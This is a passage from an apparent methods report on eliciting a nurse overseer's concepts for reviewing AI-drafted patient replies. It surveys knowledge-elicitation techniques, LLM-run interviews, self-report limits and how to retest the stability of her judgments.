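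Ericsson and Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson that the accuracy of self-reports depends on what people have to report. In their account, people can accurately report what they are attending to, at the time or immediately afterwards. Their reports become unreliable when they have to explain causes, generalize over many cases or recall something they never attended to. The shoppers were asked why they had chosen a pair, and they had probably never thought about the effect of position. By this standard, "he's written four times this week", said while reviewing R5, is good evidence about what the nurse noticed, while "I hold drafts when patients seem anxious", said a month later, is much weaker evidence.

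This defends think-aloud reports well, but critical decision interviews only partly, because they take place long after the event and ask about things that didn't happen. It also doesn't cover the most skilled judgments. When someone recognizes a situation immediately, only the result may reach their attention. The nurse, for example, may know that a message worried her without knowing which words did. Klein and MacGregor found that critical cues were particularly hard to obtain for decisions made this way, and easier to obtain when people had had time to deliberate.

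Not every hidden influence belongs in a vocabulary, though. If she holds more drafts just after lunch, an alert saying "you have just had lunch" would not help her judge a reply, so the detectors don't need the interview to uncover this influence. The objection matters most for features of the case that she would want an alert about but can't name.

### What the investigator can keep

The most reliable parts of an interview are those that don't depend on introspection, such as the decision, the text the overseer had in front of her and the order in which she opened the messages. Her reports of what she noticed while working are also good evidence that she noticed it, but they don't show that she used it. A cue she never mentions may still have affected her decisions, and a statistical model of those decisions might find it.

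Cues that the overseer recalls in an interview are worth keeping as candidates. Her reasons and her answers to "what if" questions are predictions about her own behavior, which the investigator can test. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) separates interviews from contrived tasks, which can reveal how experts reason without asking them about it. In such a task, the overseer would decide on altered drafts rather than say what she would do.

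For example, the investigator could take eight cases in which a patient asks about a medicine and write two versions of each message, identical except that only one includes the reason for the medicine. The nurse reviews one version of each message during one week and the other some weeks later, mixed with her ordinary work. In half the cases, she sees the version with the reason first. Suppose her decision changes in six cases, and each time she holds the version without the reason and sends the other. If the missing reason made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all six going in the predicted direction would be 1 in 64.

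A concept that passes this test affects her decisions even if she described her thinking incorrectly on the day she held R5. If a concept fails, she may still want an alert for it, perhaps because she thinks she should pay more attention to it. The investigator should then record it as something she wants to notice, separately from the concepts she already uses.

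## Which methods get more out of a person

A clinic might spare a nurse for four or five hours in all, which isn't enough for every method, so the investigator has to choose. People building expert systems had the same problem, because their experts were busy and expensive. There are few controlled comparisons of the methods, and most come from that field.

### The Nottingham experiments

In the late 1980s, researchers at Nottingham University began comparing structured interviews, thinking aloud, card sorting and laddering. In a structured interview, the expert outlines the task and its main rules, and the interviewer then asks when each rule applies and when it doesn't. Shadbolt's *Eliciting Expertise* calls interviews and thinking aloud natural methods, because experts might explain or show their work that way anyway. It calls sorting and laddering contrived, because most experts are unfamiliar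 with them.

*The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999) describes experiments with 32 geology students identifying igneous rocks, 32 geography students working on glacial features, eight archaeologists who knew flint tools and eight who knew pottery. Each participant used one natural method and one contrived method.

To compare the results, the researchers rewrote them all as rules in simplified English and counted the conditions, which they called clauses. "If the patient has written three times this week and each message is about something different, then ring" has two clauses. They divided the number of clauses by the total minutes spent on the session and on transcribing and coding it. The averages from the archaeologists were 0.8 to 1.6 clauses a minute (Nicholson, 1992, *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems*).

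This measure favors structured methods. Suppose a 40-minute card sort produces 60 clauses and takes 20 minutes to write up, while 40 minutes of thinking aloud produces 120 clauses and takes 160 minutes to write up. The card sort scores 60/60, or 1.0 clauses a minute. Thinking aloud scores 120/200, or 0.6, although it produces twice as many clauses.

Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990) found in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* that thinking aloud was the least efficient of the four methods they tested with archaeologists, as they had earlier found with students. However, it eventually yielded a large amount of knowledge, including some that was hard to get in other ways. Card sorting and laddering did well and tended to bring out different knowledge from the natural methods.

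The efficiency result is now out of date because software can transcribe a recording and a language model can draft the clauses for the investigator to check. If that cut the write-up in the example to 20 minutes, thinking aloud would score 2.0 and beat the card sort. The finding that different methods bring out different knowledge doesn't depend on write-up time, and it is more useful for a clinic.

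There are two other reasons for caution. The contrived method seems to have always come second, so participants already had some practice putting their knowledge into words. Small groups also gave unstable results. Burton and colleagues found that showing experts their own rules changed how much they produced, but a later Nottingham experiment with three times as many people found no effect.

### More rules, or better ones

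A large number of clauses can still leave out something essential. Shadbolt reports how a geologist sorted 18 rocks seven times, by grain size, color and so on. Writing a rule for each rock from those piles gives 18 rules of seven conditions each, or 126 clauses. But dunite, lherzolite and peridotite were in the same pile every time, so the rules don't distinguish them.

When Burton and colleagues ran the same kind of session with people who knew nothing about a subject, those people produced plausible sets of rules from common sense alone. The clinic's receptionist could probably list many sensible reasons for holding a draft reply, so a similar list from the nurse is weak evidence that she uses those reasons.

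*Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques* (Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, 1987) examined both the number and the quality of the rules that three methods drew from an expert on lighting for industrial inspection. The methods were a structured interview, a card sort and a game of "twenty questions", in which the researchers inferred her rules from the information she asked for. The card sort gave fewer rules than the other two methods. A smaller share of the rules from twenty questions could go into the finished expert system. But when the researchers mailed her the rules, the share she approved showed no evident difference between methods.

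This study included only one expert, which is too few to rank the methods, but it suggests that a card sort's shorter list isn't necessarily worse. Shadbolt, who was on the team, also concludes from it that an expert's opinion of a method doesn't show how useful the method is. Experts may distrust sorting and feel they are doing badly at it even when the results are good. If the nurse finds the cards silly, it makes more sense to explain them better than to drop them.

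Twenty questions would adapt well to oversight. The investigator could show the nurse only a draft and let her ask for anything else she needs. If she asks whether the patient has written before, she has named a cue without having to explain her reasoning.

### How much one person leaves out

The team could check the geology students' answers against a reference body of knowledge, which is usually missing. Individual students covered only about 30% of it, although the 32 students together covered it well. The experiment with geography students gave some support to this result.

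The students were competent and misidentified very few rocks while thinking aloud. Shadbolt and Burton's explanation was that people leave much of their decision-making unsaid in any one session, and they suspected this was a general problem.

The 30% result is a reason to expect gaps in what a session elicits, but it doesn't estimate how much the nurse would reveal. The reference contained what a student needed to know, but some students may have identified rocks without using all of it, and so revealed more than 30% of the concepts they used. A reference like this also leaves out private distinctions such as "I'd want to ring this one", so a session could cover everything in it and still miss the concept that matters most.

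If the nurse never mentions a concept, the investigator has to fill the gap with other cases and other methods. Asking her colleagues would work for an expert system, which can use knowledge from anyone, but here the aim is to find the nurse's own concepts.

Researchers can rarely measure coverage, because there is usually no complete list to compare with. Shadbolt and colleagues point out that people elicit expertise because it is scarce, and there is usually no greater expert who can say what is missing. Studies that use students or everyday subjects avoid this problem, but we learn less about experts from them.

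A clinic can use the nurse's past decisions to partly check whether the sessions found all her concepts. For example, the investigator could take 30 held drafts from the log, leaving out those reserved for testing, and ask which listed concepts apply to each one. If the list can't account for 6 of them, the sessions have missed the reasons for about a fifth of her holds. With only 30 drafts, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%, but even the low figure would justify another session, and those six drafts are the obvious ones to discuss in it. This check works only if the concepts are narrow, because a concept as broad as "not good enough" would account for every hold.

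### From a person's concepts to rules that reproduce decisions

Nicholson tested whether rules made from a person's own distinctions would classify things as that person does, and whether a repertory grid would give better rules than asking for examples. This test is closer to what a detector builder needs.

His 32 volunteers were students, academics and staff of a computer company. Each worked alone with a program he had written, on a set of eight objects familiar to any office worker. In one session, they completed a repertory grid on the objects, using triads. In the other, they listed the attributes they thought would tell the objects apart, with the possible values of each, and then described an example of every object. The sessions were in random order, at least a week apart. Twenty-two people completed both.

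In both sessions, the program turned the answers into rules with a standard algorithm called ID3. ID3 picks the attribute that best separates the examples, splits them by its values, and repeats this within each group until every group contains one kind of object. To test the rules, the program generated new descriptions by choosing a random value for each attribute. The volunteer named the object each description seemed to describe, and accuracy was the share of descriptions for which the rules gave the same name.

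| | Repertory grid | Listing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the person's own classifications | 72% | 77% |
| Minutes for the whole session | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| Minutes to produce constructs or attributes | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Minutes to classify the test descriptions | 13.9 | 10.8 |

The difference in accuracy was not significant. Nicholson concludes that the two methods are equally effective, but his data don't support a claim that strong, since they are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 8 percentage points for the grid to about 18 points for listing examples. The grid took significantly longer, partly because people had to compare objects in threes. Nicholson thinks the program frustrated people by repeating similar triads near the end. The grid also tended to produce more attributes, and negative ones such as "non-metallic", which may have made the test descriptions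 slower to read.

In the experiment, people supplied distinctions in their own words without an interviewer, and a simple algorithm turned these into rules that often reproduced their choices. The experiment gave no evidence that the grid's elaborate comparisons make the rules more accurate, so an investigator who is short of time could reasonably start by asking the nurse what she looks for.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a detector would work. A random combination of attributes may describe nothing that exists, so Nicholson told volunteers to consider the attributes one at a time, in the order the rules used them. He admits that the volunteers were therefore partly predicting what the program would conclude. Individual scores ranged from 9.4% to 100%, and he suspects that some people understood the task much better than others.

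The test also skipped the hardest step, recognizing the concepts in a case. The test descriptions already stated the value of every attribute, so Nicholson's program only had to make decisions from them, like f in a concept bottleneck model. For the nurse, this would be like telling the software that a patient "keeps coming back with a new question" and checking only whether it recommends holding the draft, when a real detector has to recognize that behavior from the messages.

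Eight everyday objects are also an easy subject. Three yes-or-no distinctions can separate eight things, so a person could leave out most of what they know and still give perfect rules. People also agree on what the objects are, and the right name doesn't depend on context, whereas the nurse's decisions on R6 and R7 did. Nicholson argues that large problems often break down into small classifications like his. That may be true of some expert systems, but it doesn't help when the difficulty is finding out which classifications someone makes.

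### Interviews run by language models

Software has run elicitation sessions for decades, including the on-screen sorts that Rugg and colleagues tested. Nicholson's volunteers needed only a short exercise to learn his program. But those programs asked fixed questions, and some answers need a follow-up. When the nurse says she "didn't like" a draft, for example, someone has to ask what she had just read.

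Language models can ask that sort of follow-up question. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had models question people about what they wanted from a task. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves or examples they labeled.

Much of the later work concerns software requirements, where an interviewer must find out what a client needs, including what the client hasn't thought to mention. In *LLMREI* (2025), two interviewing chatbots questioned people who played the client in a prepared scenario, either a hair and nail salon or a ski resort that needed a booking system. Role-play gives researchers a reference standard they usually lack, because they know what is in the scenario. It is less useful for judging whether a model could interview the nurse, because someone playing a salon owner isn't answering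 from years of habit.

Models seem to have struggled to uncover unstated needs. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) provides an environment for testing models as interviewers. According to *From Chat to Interview* (2026), those tests showed that models left to chat freely often failed to uncover implicit requirements systematically, and asked generic questions early on. Models have improved quickly since, so a clinic should test a current one rather than rely on that result. *From Chat to Interview* addresses the problem by giving the model structured interviewing experience to work from, which is sensible with any model.

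The structure can be simple. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), researchers told a version of ChatGPT to ask one question at a time, wait for the answer, avoid judgmental language and request concrete examples when an answer was vague. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) adds a prioritized list of topics, a check that each new question differs from earlier ones, and questions matched to the person's expertise. For the nurse, the topics could be the cues, goals and alternatives that a critical decision interview covers.

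A model can also start from the person's own material. In *Data Therapist* (2025), experts in computer security, molecular biology and accounting uploaded their data, and the system asked questions about it or let them add notes directly. A similar system could pick held drafts from the clinic's log and ask about them, provided the clinic can keep the patients' records private.

The best reason to use a model may be its availability. No investigator can sit beside the nurse for two months, but a model could ask her two questions whenever she holds back a draft that the current concepts don't account for, while she still remembers what she noticed. She would need a way to decline the questions, because forty drafts may be waiting.

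When a model interviews the overseer, the main danger is that the model supplies the concepts. If it asks "Was the tone too reassuring?", the overseer may say yes because the question sounds reasonable. The investigator should tell the model never to suggest reasons or names for concepts, and should check the transcripts for words that the model used before the overseer did.

*Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes a good way to test an AI interviewer before it interviews anyone. The researchers were building an AI version of a specialized interview about people's moment-to-moment experience. They gave it participants' answers from interviews that experts had conducted, and compared what it chose to do next with what the human interviewer did at the same point. The inventor of the interview method also reviewed the AI's transcripts. A clinic could test the interview about the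 ibuprofen reply the same way, stopping at "I didn't like it" to see whether the model asks what she had just read or changes the subject.

### Inferring concepts without an interview

A language model might also infer the nurse's concepts from her decisions, without an interview. Cho, Funk and colleagues tried this with math tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). They gave GPT-4o, now an old model, 320 conversations in which a student had made a mistake, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and asked it to extract the steps in the experts' thinking. They compared the result with a three-step framework that other researchers had built from interviews with four expert tutors.

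GPT-4o then used each set of steps to write replies to new mistakes, and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human-sounding they were. Replies based on the steps inferred from conversations scored 0.25 points higher on average than those based on the interview framework. Steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did no better than the framework, so the experts' replies helped.

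The gain was mostly in tone. Replies improved by 0.45 points for caring, but the 0.17-point gain for usefulness was not significant. The pattern was the same when novice tutors wrote replies using the steps. Tutors following the inferred steps had to acknowledge the student's effort and end with encouragement, whereas encouragement was only one of many options in the interview framework.

This is good evidence that a model can write helpful guidance from examples of expert work, but much weaker evidence that the guidance describes how the experts think, despite the paper's title. The replies based on the inferred steps scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies, which is odd if the steps captured what the experts do. The steps may instead have captured GPT-4o's standard for a good reply.

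The approach is still an easy way to find candidate distinctions. The investigator could use a model to search a hundred of the nurse's past decisions, with the charts and earlier messages, for distinctions that separate the drafts she held from those she sent. For example, she might hold drafts when a patient wants a remedy but doesn't say what for. She shouldn't be the only judge of a proposed distinction, since it's easy to agree with a plausible one. The investigator can test it on other drafts, as with any reason she comes up with herself.

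### Combining methods

Shadbolt advises against relying on interviews alone because self-report has limits. The Nottingham results support pairing a natural method with a contrived one. The order matters less, though Nicholson's data weakly suggest using the grid early. People took 10.5 minutes to produce constructs when they began with the grid and 12.8 when they had already listed attributes freely. Listing attributes took 10.9 minutes when they did that first and 7.7 after the grid.

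A reasonable plan for the nurse is to have her think aloud for half an hour over ordinary drafts, complete a grid on the ten replies, and then go through one puzzling decision in detail. This takes about four hours. Laddering can be saved for concepts that still lack visible signs, and a card sort can be added if her choices go beyond send and hold. Shadbolt recommends recording the contrived tasks too, because experts make many useful asides while sorting.

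The interviewer's skill and the nurse's temperament will also affect the results. Nicholson describes an experiment by Agarwal and Tanniru with 30 managers, in which novice interviewers did better with a method they had been trained in than with one they had not. In another Nottingham experiment, introverts took longer to interview than extroverts but produced more rules, so a quiet nurse may need a longer session.

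| Purpose | Method to try | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learn general rules and their exceptions | Structured interview | She may give textbook rules or invented reasons |
| See what she notices, and in what order | Thinking aloud | Covers few cases |
| Understand one difficult decision | Critical decision interview | Similar incidents can merge in memory when work is busy |
| Find what separates similar drafts | Repertory grid | Slow, and produces many negations |
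| Find several ways of grouping drafts | Repeated card sort | Can miss exceptions |
| Find the visible signs of a concept | Laddering downward | She may guess at signs she doesn't use |
| Ask about holds as they happen | Language model interviewer | May put words in her mouth |
| Find patterns she hasn't mentioned | Language model reading past decisions | The patterns may not be hers |

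## Whether the same person gives the same concepts twice

Suppose the nurse repeats her sessions six weeks later. She may not mention wanting to ring a patient. She may mention it but apply it to different drafts. Or she may apply it to the same drafts but no longer connect it with patients who keep coming back. These are three kinds of unreliability, and researchers measure each differently. Most of the reliability figures come from repertory grids, and Yorke reviewed the older figures.

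### Whether the same concepts come up

Hunt asked students for constructs twice, using two different lists of roles to be filled by people they knew. About 70% of the constructs appeared both times. Fjeld and Landfield repeated the exercise after two weeks and found correlations near 0.80, whether or not the students named the same acquaintances. These results suggest that the nurse's concepts won't depend too heavily on which ten replies she sees.

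Both figures depend on someone deciding when two constructs are the same. If the nurse says "I'd want to ring this one" in May and "needs a conversation" in July, the investigator can't tell from the words whether she has one concept or two. The investigator can decide more safely by having her rate the same replies on both constructs and then calculating the match score.

### Whether the same cases get the same ratings

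A detector learns from the overseer's judgments of particular drafts, so it depends most on those judgments being stable. Fjeld and Landfield had people assign 15 acquaintances to the poles of 15 constructs of their own, with options for "not able to decide" and "not applicable". Two weeks later, 83% of the assignments were the same.

For rating scales, Yorke used an index that compares each rating with its earlier value:

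stability = 1 − (total change) / (largest total change possible from the first ratings).

Suppose the nurse's ratings of six replies on "ring" go from 1, 1, 2, 5, 4, 5 to 1, 2, 2, 5, 3, 4. The ratings have moved 3 points in total, out of a possible 4 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 22, so the stability is 1 − 3/22, or 0.86. Someone rating at random would score about 0.5, so these figures are less impressive than they look.

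When new science teachers in Yorke's study rated the same activities again after about four days, agreement between their two sets of ratings ranged from 0.66 to 0.81, with a median of 0.75. At the end of the school year, with new constructs, the median was 0.81. Ten experienced teachers who rated their own pupils a week apart were slightly more consistent, with a median of about 0.86.

A person may also notice the same thing twice but name it differently the second time. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption". She did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels. Shvets was the only human reader and had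 designed the labels herself, so the result may not apply to anyone else. A clinic could easily test the distinction by having the nurse underline the sentence that bothers her before she names the problem. If she underlines the same sentence both times but names the problem differently, her attention is stable and the vocabulary needs revising.

### Whether the concepts stay related

Suppose the ratings on "ring" and "repeat" match closely in both sessions. The nurse may still have changed many ratings between sessions, because the two constructs will still match if she moves the same replies in the same direction on both. Stable relations between constructs are therefore weak evidence that a detector's training labels are stable, although most of the research measures these relations.

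Results vary widely. When Bannister and Mair had people rank common objects on physical properties, the pattern of relations was very similar six weeks later, at 0.93. When people ranked ten photographs of strangers on personal qualities, the figure was 0.86. In another study with fifteen photographs it was only 0.56, perhaps because many of the faces seemed middling and people had little reason to rank one above another. Mair and Boyd found average correlations of 0.43 to 0.72 over two weeks, but individuals ranged from −0.56 to 0.93. Bavelas and colleagues (1976) tested many scores that researchers calculate from grids, and most had reliabilities of 0.26 to 0.66. Yorke found errors in their statistical reasoning and couldn't tell what some of the scores measured. Across the studies he reviewed, average stability centered on about 0.60.

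Later studies found higher stability. Smith (2000), in *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids*, interviewed 20 primary school teachers three times over a year, and the relations among each teacher's constructs had an average stability of 0.77. Grice, Burkley and colleagues (2004), in *A Sentence Completion Task for Eliciting Personal Constructs in Specific Domains*, had students finish sentences such as "Succeeding in mathematics makes me feel", supply an opposite for each answer, and rate eight people on the resulting scales. A week later the students repeated the whole task and were free to give different answers. The pattern of similarities among the eight people still had an average stability of 0.82 for mathematics and 0.88 for athletics. However, the eight included the student's ideal self and the self they would least like to be, which are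 probably easy to tell apart. Rating only borderline drafts would be a harder test.

Group averages are a poor guide to how reliable one nurse is, so the clinic has to measure its own overseer's reliability. Sperlinger's study is often quoted for a reliability of 0.95 after nearly eight months, but Yorke points out that this figure compares averages over the whole group. For individuals, the average was 0.57, and four of the 18 people scored between −0.06 and 0.18.

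A slip can also make a person's concepts look less stable than they are. One teacher in Yorke's study seems to have reversed one of the eleven scales on the second occasion. That scale was in 10 of the 55 pairs of constructs, which was enough to lower the stability of the relations between constructs to 0.50. Without that scale, the stability was 0.96.

### Supplied and elicited constructs

Constructs supplied by the researcher have sometimes been more stable than people's own. Tripodi and Bieri scored how differently each person used their constructs, and after a week the score's reliability was 0.86 with supplied constructs and 0.76 with elicited ones. Gathercole and colleagues also found higher stability with supplied constructs, but psychiatric patients used the supplied constructs while other people used their own, so differences between the groups may explain the result. The supplied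 constructs were also strongly evaluative, which may have made them easier to apply.

The clinic's manager could take this as a reason to use the standard labels, and a label with an agreed meaning does give the nurse less room to reinterpret it. But the nurse could apply "contradicts the chart" with perfect consistency and still hold drafts for other reasons. Yorke also concludes that stability tends to rise when constructs are personally meaningful, so the nurse's own concepts may stay stable if the investigator carefully records what she means by them.

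### Stable but incomplete

Some users of grids have treated consistency as evidence that a grid captures a representative sample of a person's constructs. Yorke objects that a sample can be consistent without being representative, just as finding a bent gun barrel in every fairground shooting gallery wouldn't show that manufacturers can't make straight ones.

The best example is Yorke's 14 new science teachers, who brought up discipline in only two of their 27 grids, although he had mildly prompted them toward classroom management. They talked instead about the aims of science teaching, the subject matter and how authoritarian a teacher should be. They rated what they had mentioned fairly consistently, with median stabilities of 0.75 and 0.81, but mostly left out the worry about discipline at both the start and the end of the year.

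Kerry found something similar among primary school teachers, who tended not to name pupils' reading ability as important in the classroom but chose it when they saw it on a checklist. Repeating the session could easily miss such a concept again.

Two sessions can still give a rough minimum for the number of concepts the nurse hasn't named. Suppose she names 12 concepts each time, and 8 of them are the same. If every concept were equally likely to come up, and naming one in the first session didn't affect whether she named it in the second, then the first session brought out about 8/12 of all her concepts. That implies a total of 12 ÷ (8/12), or 18. She has named 16 different concepts, so about two are missing. But some concepts come to mind more easily than others and tend to turn up both times, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. A concept like discipline,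 which hardly ever comes up, barely affects the calculation.

### Telling change from noise

Kelly would have objected to treating every difference as an error. He described people as "a form of motion", and in his view low consistency may mean that a person has changed. Bannister and Mair therefore wanted to predict both when people would stay the same and when they would change. The objection is reasonable, but an investigator who doesn't measure noise separately could use it to excuse any result.

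One way to tell real change from noise is to retest the nurse after a few days, when she has had little reason to change, and again after several weeks. If her ratings differ as much after four days as after six weeks, the six-week differences are probably noise. The short retest also gives a threshold for judging later changes, which is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the changes in her ratings. If four of her ten ratings on "ring" move by one point in four days, two up and two down, the standard deviation is 0.67 and the threshold is 1.3. A later one-point change on a single reply could then easily be noise, but a two-point change probably isn't. With only ten replies and a five-point scale, this is a rough guide.

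Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used this method with 63 researchers, who rated AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher also rated the same human-written idea in both rounds, without being told that it would return. The reliability of the overall rating for that idea was 0.59, where 1 means identical ratings. A researcher's rating had to change by 4.4 points on a 0–10 scale to be clearly more than noise. Reliability for single criteria ranged from 0.28 for clarity to 0.63 for acceptability. Clarity was also one of the strongest predictors of the overall rating, so an important criterion can be among the least repeatable.

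The study is better evidence of noise than of the drift named in its title. The repeated idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01. The weight the researchers gave each criterion didn't change detectably either.

The repeated idea was most useful for checking an apparent improvement. Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to pick the AI-generated ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. But the repeated idea's score rose by more than that, even though the idea was unchanged. After correction, the difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so the tuning may have helped a little or not at all.

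The nurse may also change her mind about a case without changing the concept. Fransella and Joyston-Bechal followed a psychotherapy group for a year and found that the relations among the constructs stayed much the same, but the members came to see one another quite differently. Similarly, if the nurse learns that a patient writes every week because the clinic told him to, she should rate his messages differently on "ring", and the detector needs that information too.

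### Concepts that shift during judging

People's concepts sometimes change because judging cases teaches them what they want. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes nine machine learning experts who labeled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label 81.7% of the time on average. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found that people contradicted themselves about 25% of the time in four language tasks, and that researchers rarely report how well people agree with themselves.

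The direction of the changes can show whether a person's standard has changed. Random slips should change yes to no about as often as no to yes. Suppose the nurse changes 36 of 200 decisions, 27 from send to hold and 9 from hold to send. Random slips would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 250 tries, so she has probably become stricter. In Amershi's data, six of the nine experts had changed significantly by a test of this kind.

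Kulesza and colleagues proposed structured labeling, in which people sort items within "yes" and "no" into smaller groups that they name themselves. Someone deciding whether pages are about cats might make a group for lions and later move the whole group from "yes" to "no". People revised their labels more often with this method and ended up more consistent. The nurse could put messages that the clinic asked for into a separate group and decide later whether they count as "keeps coming back".

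Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed the same problem when nine practitioners built automatic checks on the output of a language model that picked out well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. As the practitioners graded outputs, they wanted to add criteria for new kinds of mistake, and they reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but could only work out their criteria by grading. One gave some outputs bad grades only to be consistent with their earlier grades, so consistent answers can also hide a change of mind.

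It is unclear whether criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues suspect that more time wouldn't be enough, because the criteria depended on the outputs people happened to see. Their practitioners had at most 40 minutes, which is too short to test this. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes and raises the question of whether people were revising their criteria or only reacting to the examples in front of them. An investigator can check by giving the nurse a fresh random batch. If three false reassurances in one morning have made her temporarily suspicious of all reassurance, the effect should fade over a batch of ordinary drafts, whereas a revision of her criteria should last.

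*Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system meant to prompt these changes earlier. It shows people borderline images while they define a concept such as "healthy food", and rewrites the definition after each batch. Nine people each used it for one concept and searched for borderline images by hand for another. They found that the system took less effort, and its classifiers improved more over a simple prompt than those from the manual sessions. But the participants labeled the test images straight after defining the concept, so the study doesn't show whether they would have held to the definition a month later. Wang and colleagues also avoided giving anyone the same concept twice, because the first session would already have fixed its boundary in their mind. The nurse's first session may have the same effect on her.

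### How well a detector can agree with her

An overseer's inconsistency limits how well any detector can appear to perform. Suppose the nurse has a settled yes-or-no judgment about whether "reassures beyond the facts" applies to each draft, but her answers depart from it at random 10% of the time. Her answers in two sessions match if both follow her settled judgment (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both depart from it (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so she agrees with herself 82% of the time. A perfect detector always gives her settled judgment, so it matches her answers in either session 90% of the time. That is more often than she agrees with herself, but the detector would still appear to be wrong about one draft in ten.

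The calculation also works backwards. If a is the share of drafts on which her two sessions agree, her rate of random departures is

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2,

and the ceiling for a detector is 1 − e.

This assumes that her settled judgment stays the same between sessions, that she is equally likely to depart from it on every draft, and that departing from it once doesn't make her more likely to do so again on the same draft. The nine experts' average of 81.7% is almost exactly the 82% in the example, but this doesn't show that their ceiling was 90%, because most of them had changed their standard. If the nurse remembers her earlier answers, she will agree with herself too often and the estimated ceiling will be too high.

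Equal slips are the least realistic assumption. Suppose instead that she is certain about 64% of drafts and effectively tosses a coin on the other 36%. She still agrees with herself 82% of the time (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5), but no detector can be expected to agree with her more often than that. If her standard hasn't moved and she doesn't remember her answers, 82% self-agreement means that the ceiling on a detector's expected agreement with her is somewhere between 82% and 90%.

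Overall agreement is also misleading for rare concepts. Suppose she marks 10 of 200 drafts as "contradicts the chart" in each session, but only 5 of them are the same drafts both times. She agrees with herself on 95% of the drafts, because most of them plainly don't contradict the chart. Yet she has repeated only half of her marks, and kappa is 0.47. The investigator should report both overall agreement and how many marks she repeated.

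Random slips are fairly easy to reduce. The nurse can judge the test drafts twice and take a third look at those where her answers differ. With 10% random slips, she would need a third look at about 36 of 200 drafts. The majority answer would match her settled judgment 97% of the time, so a perfect detector would score 97% against it. A third look doesn't help with drafts she answers at random, so those need an "unsure" label.

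### A retest protocol

The ten replies from the first session and the ten set aside for the second are enough for a basic retest.

1. After the first session, write down each concept with the nurse's explanation and the reply that prompted it. Don't tell her what happened after R9 and R10 until the retests are over.
2. About four days later, have her rate R1 to R10 again on her own concepts. Shuffle the replies, hide the old ratings and keep each scale in the same direction. The differences are the estimate of noise.
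3. About six weeks later, begin with the new replies, R11 to R20, and elicit concepts from scratch. If she sees her old list first, she will probably repeat it.
4. Then bring out the old list. Have her rate all twenty replies on both the old and the new concepts, and use the ratings to find those that have returned under another name.
5. Have her decide again whether to send or hold R1 to R10. If her decisions have changed too, she may have changed how she works.
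6. Only when she has finished rating, show her the largest differences and ask about them. Also ask what has happened at work since, such as a new protocol or a patient who came to harm.

The investigator should check the overseer's explanations from the last step on further drafts. A six-week gap is a compromise, since she will remember the replies after a short gap and may have changed after a long one.

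### What to do with an unstable concept

An unstable concept may still be important, and the right response depends on how it varies.

| What the retest shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new name, but the same ratings | Treat it as one concept and let her choose the name |
| She doesn't mention it the second time, but rates it consistently when reminded | Keep it; she forgot to mention it |
| Ratings differ only on borderline replies | Keep it, and record those replies as borderline |
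| Ratings move mostly in one direction | Ask what changed, then have her judge the old training examples again by the new standard |
| Ratings scatter even on clear replies | Look for two concepts under one name; if there aren't two, don't build a detector yet |

"Can't wait" could easily end up in the last row, because the nurse used it for two different dangers, serious illness and the wrong tablet. If she thinks of illness in one session and tablets in the other, her ratings will scatter. Splitting the concept may give two stable ones. If a concept still scatters after that, the software can ask her a question such as "Is there a reason to ring this patient?" without suggesting an answer.

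The retest also needs repeating occasionally. Shankar and colleagues warn that any change to the model or its instructions can shift people's criteria, because they start to see different mistakes. The clinic could add a few old drafts to the nurse's queue each month, with sending switched off, and compare her decisions with the earlier ones. If she now holds drafts she previously sent, the investigator should find out why before anyone retrains a detector on her latest decisions.

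## Writing the concepts down as a specification

After the retests, the investigator has grid rows, pile names, ladders and interview notes, many of which describe the same few distinctions in different words. Someone still has to turn them into a concept vocabulary, usually by writing a specification for each concept. A concept specification is complete enough for another person to apply the concept to a new draft and usually agree with the nurse.

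### Why a name isn't enough

*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four research projects that label news reports as protests. One project requires at least three participants, another requires "a large number", and a third sets no minimum. One counts labor strikes and another excludes them. The same report can be labeled a protest in one dataset but not in another. Neither dataset is wrong, because the projects study different things.

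Halterman and Keith distinguish between errors caused by an incomplete definition and errors in applying a complete one. In their simulations, a more accurate language model did not remove the bias caused by an incomplete definition. They also note that human coders used to expose gaps by asking questions, such as whether strikes count as protests, whereas a language model given only the word "protest" will produce a plausible label anyway. The clinic can still get those questions by giving one of the nurse's colleagues a draft specification and twenty replies to rate. The nurse can then clarify the specification wherever the colleague had to ask.

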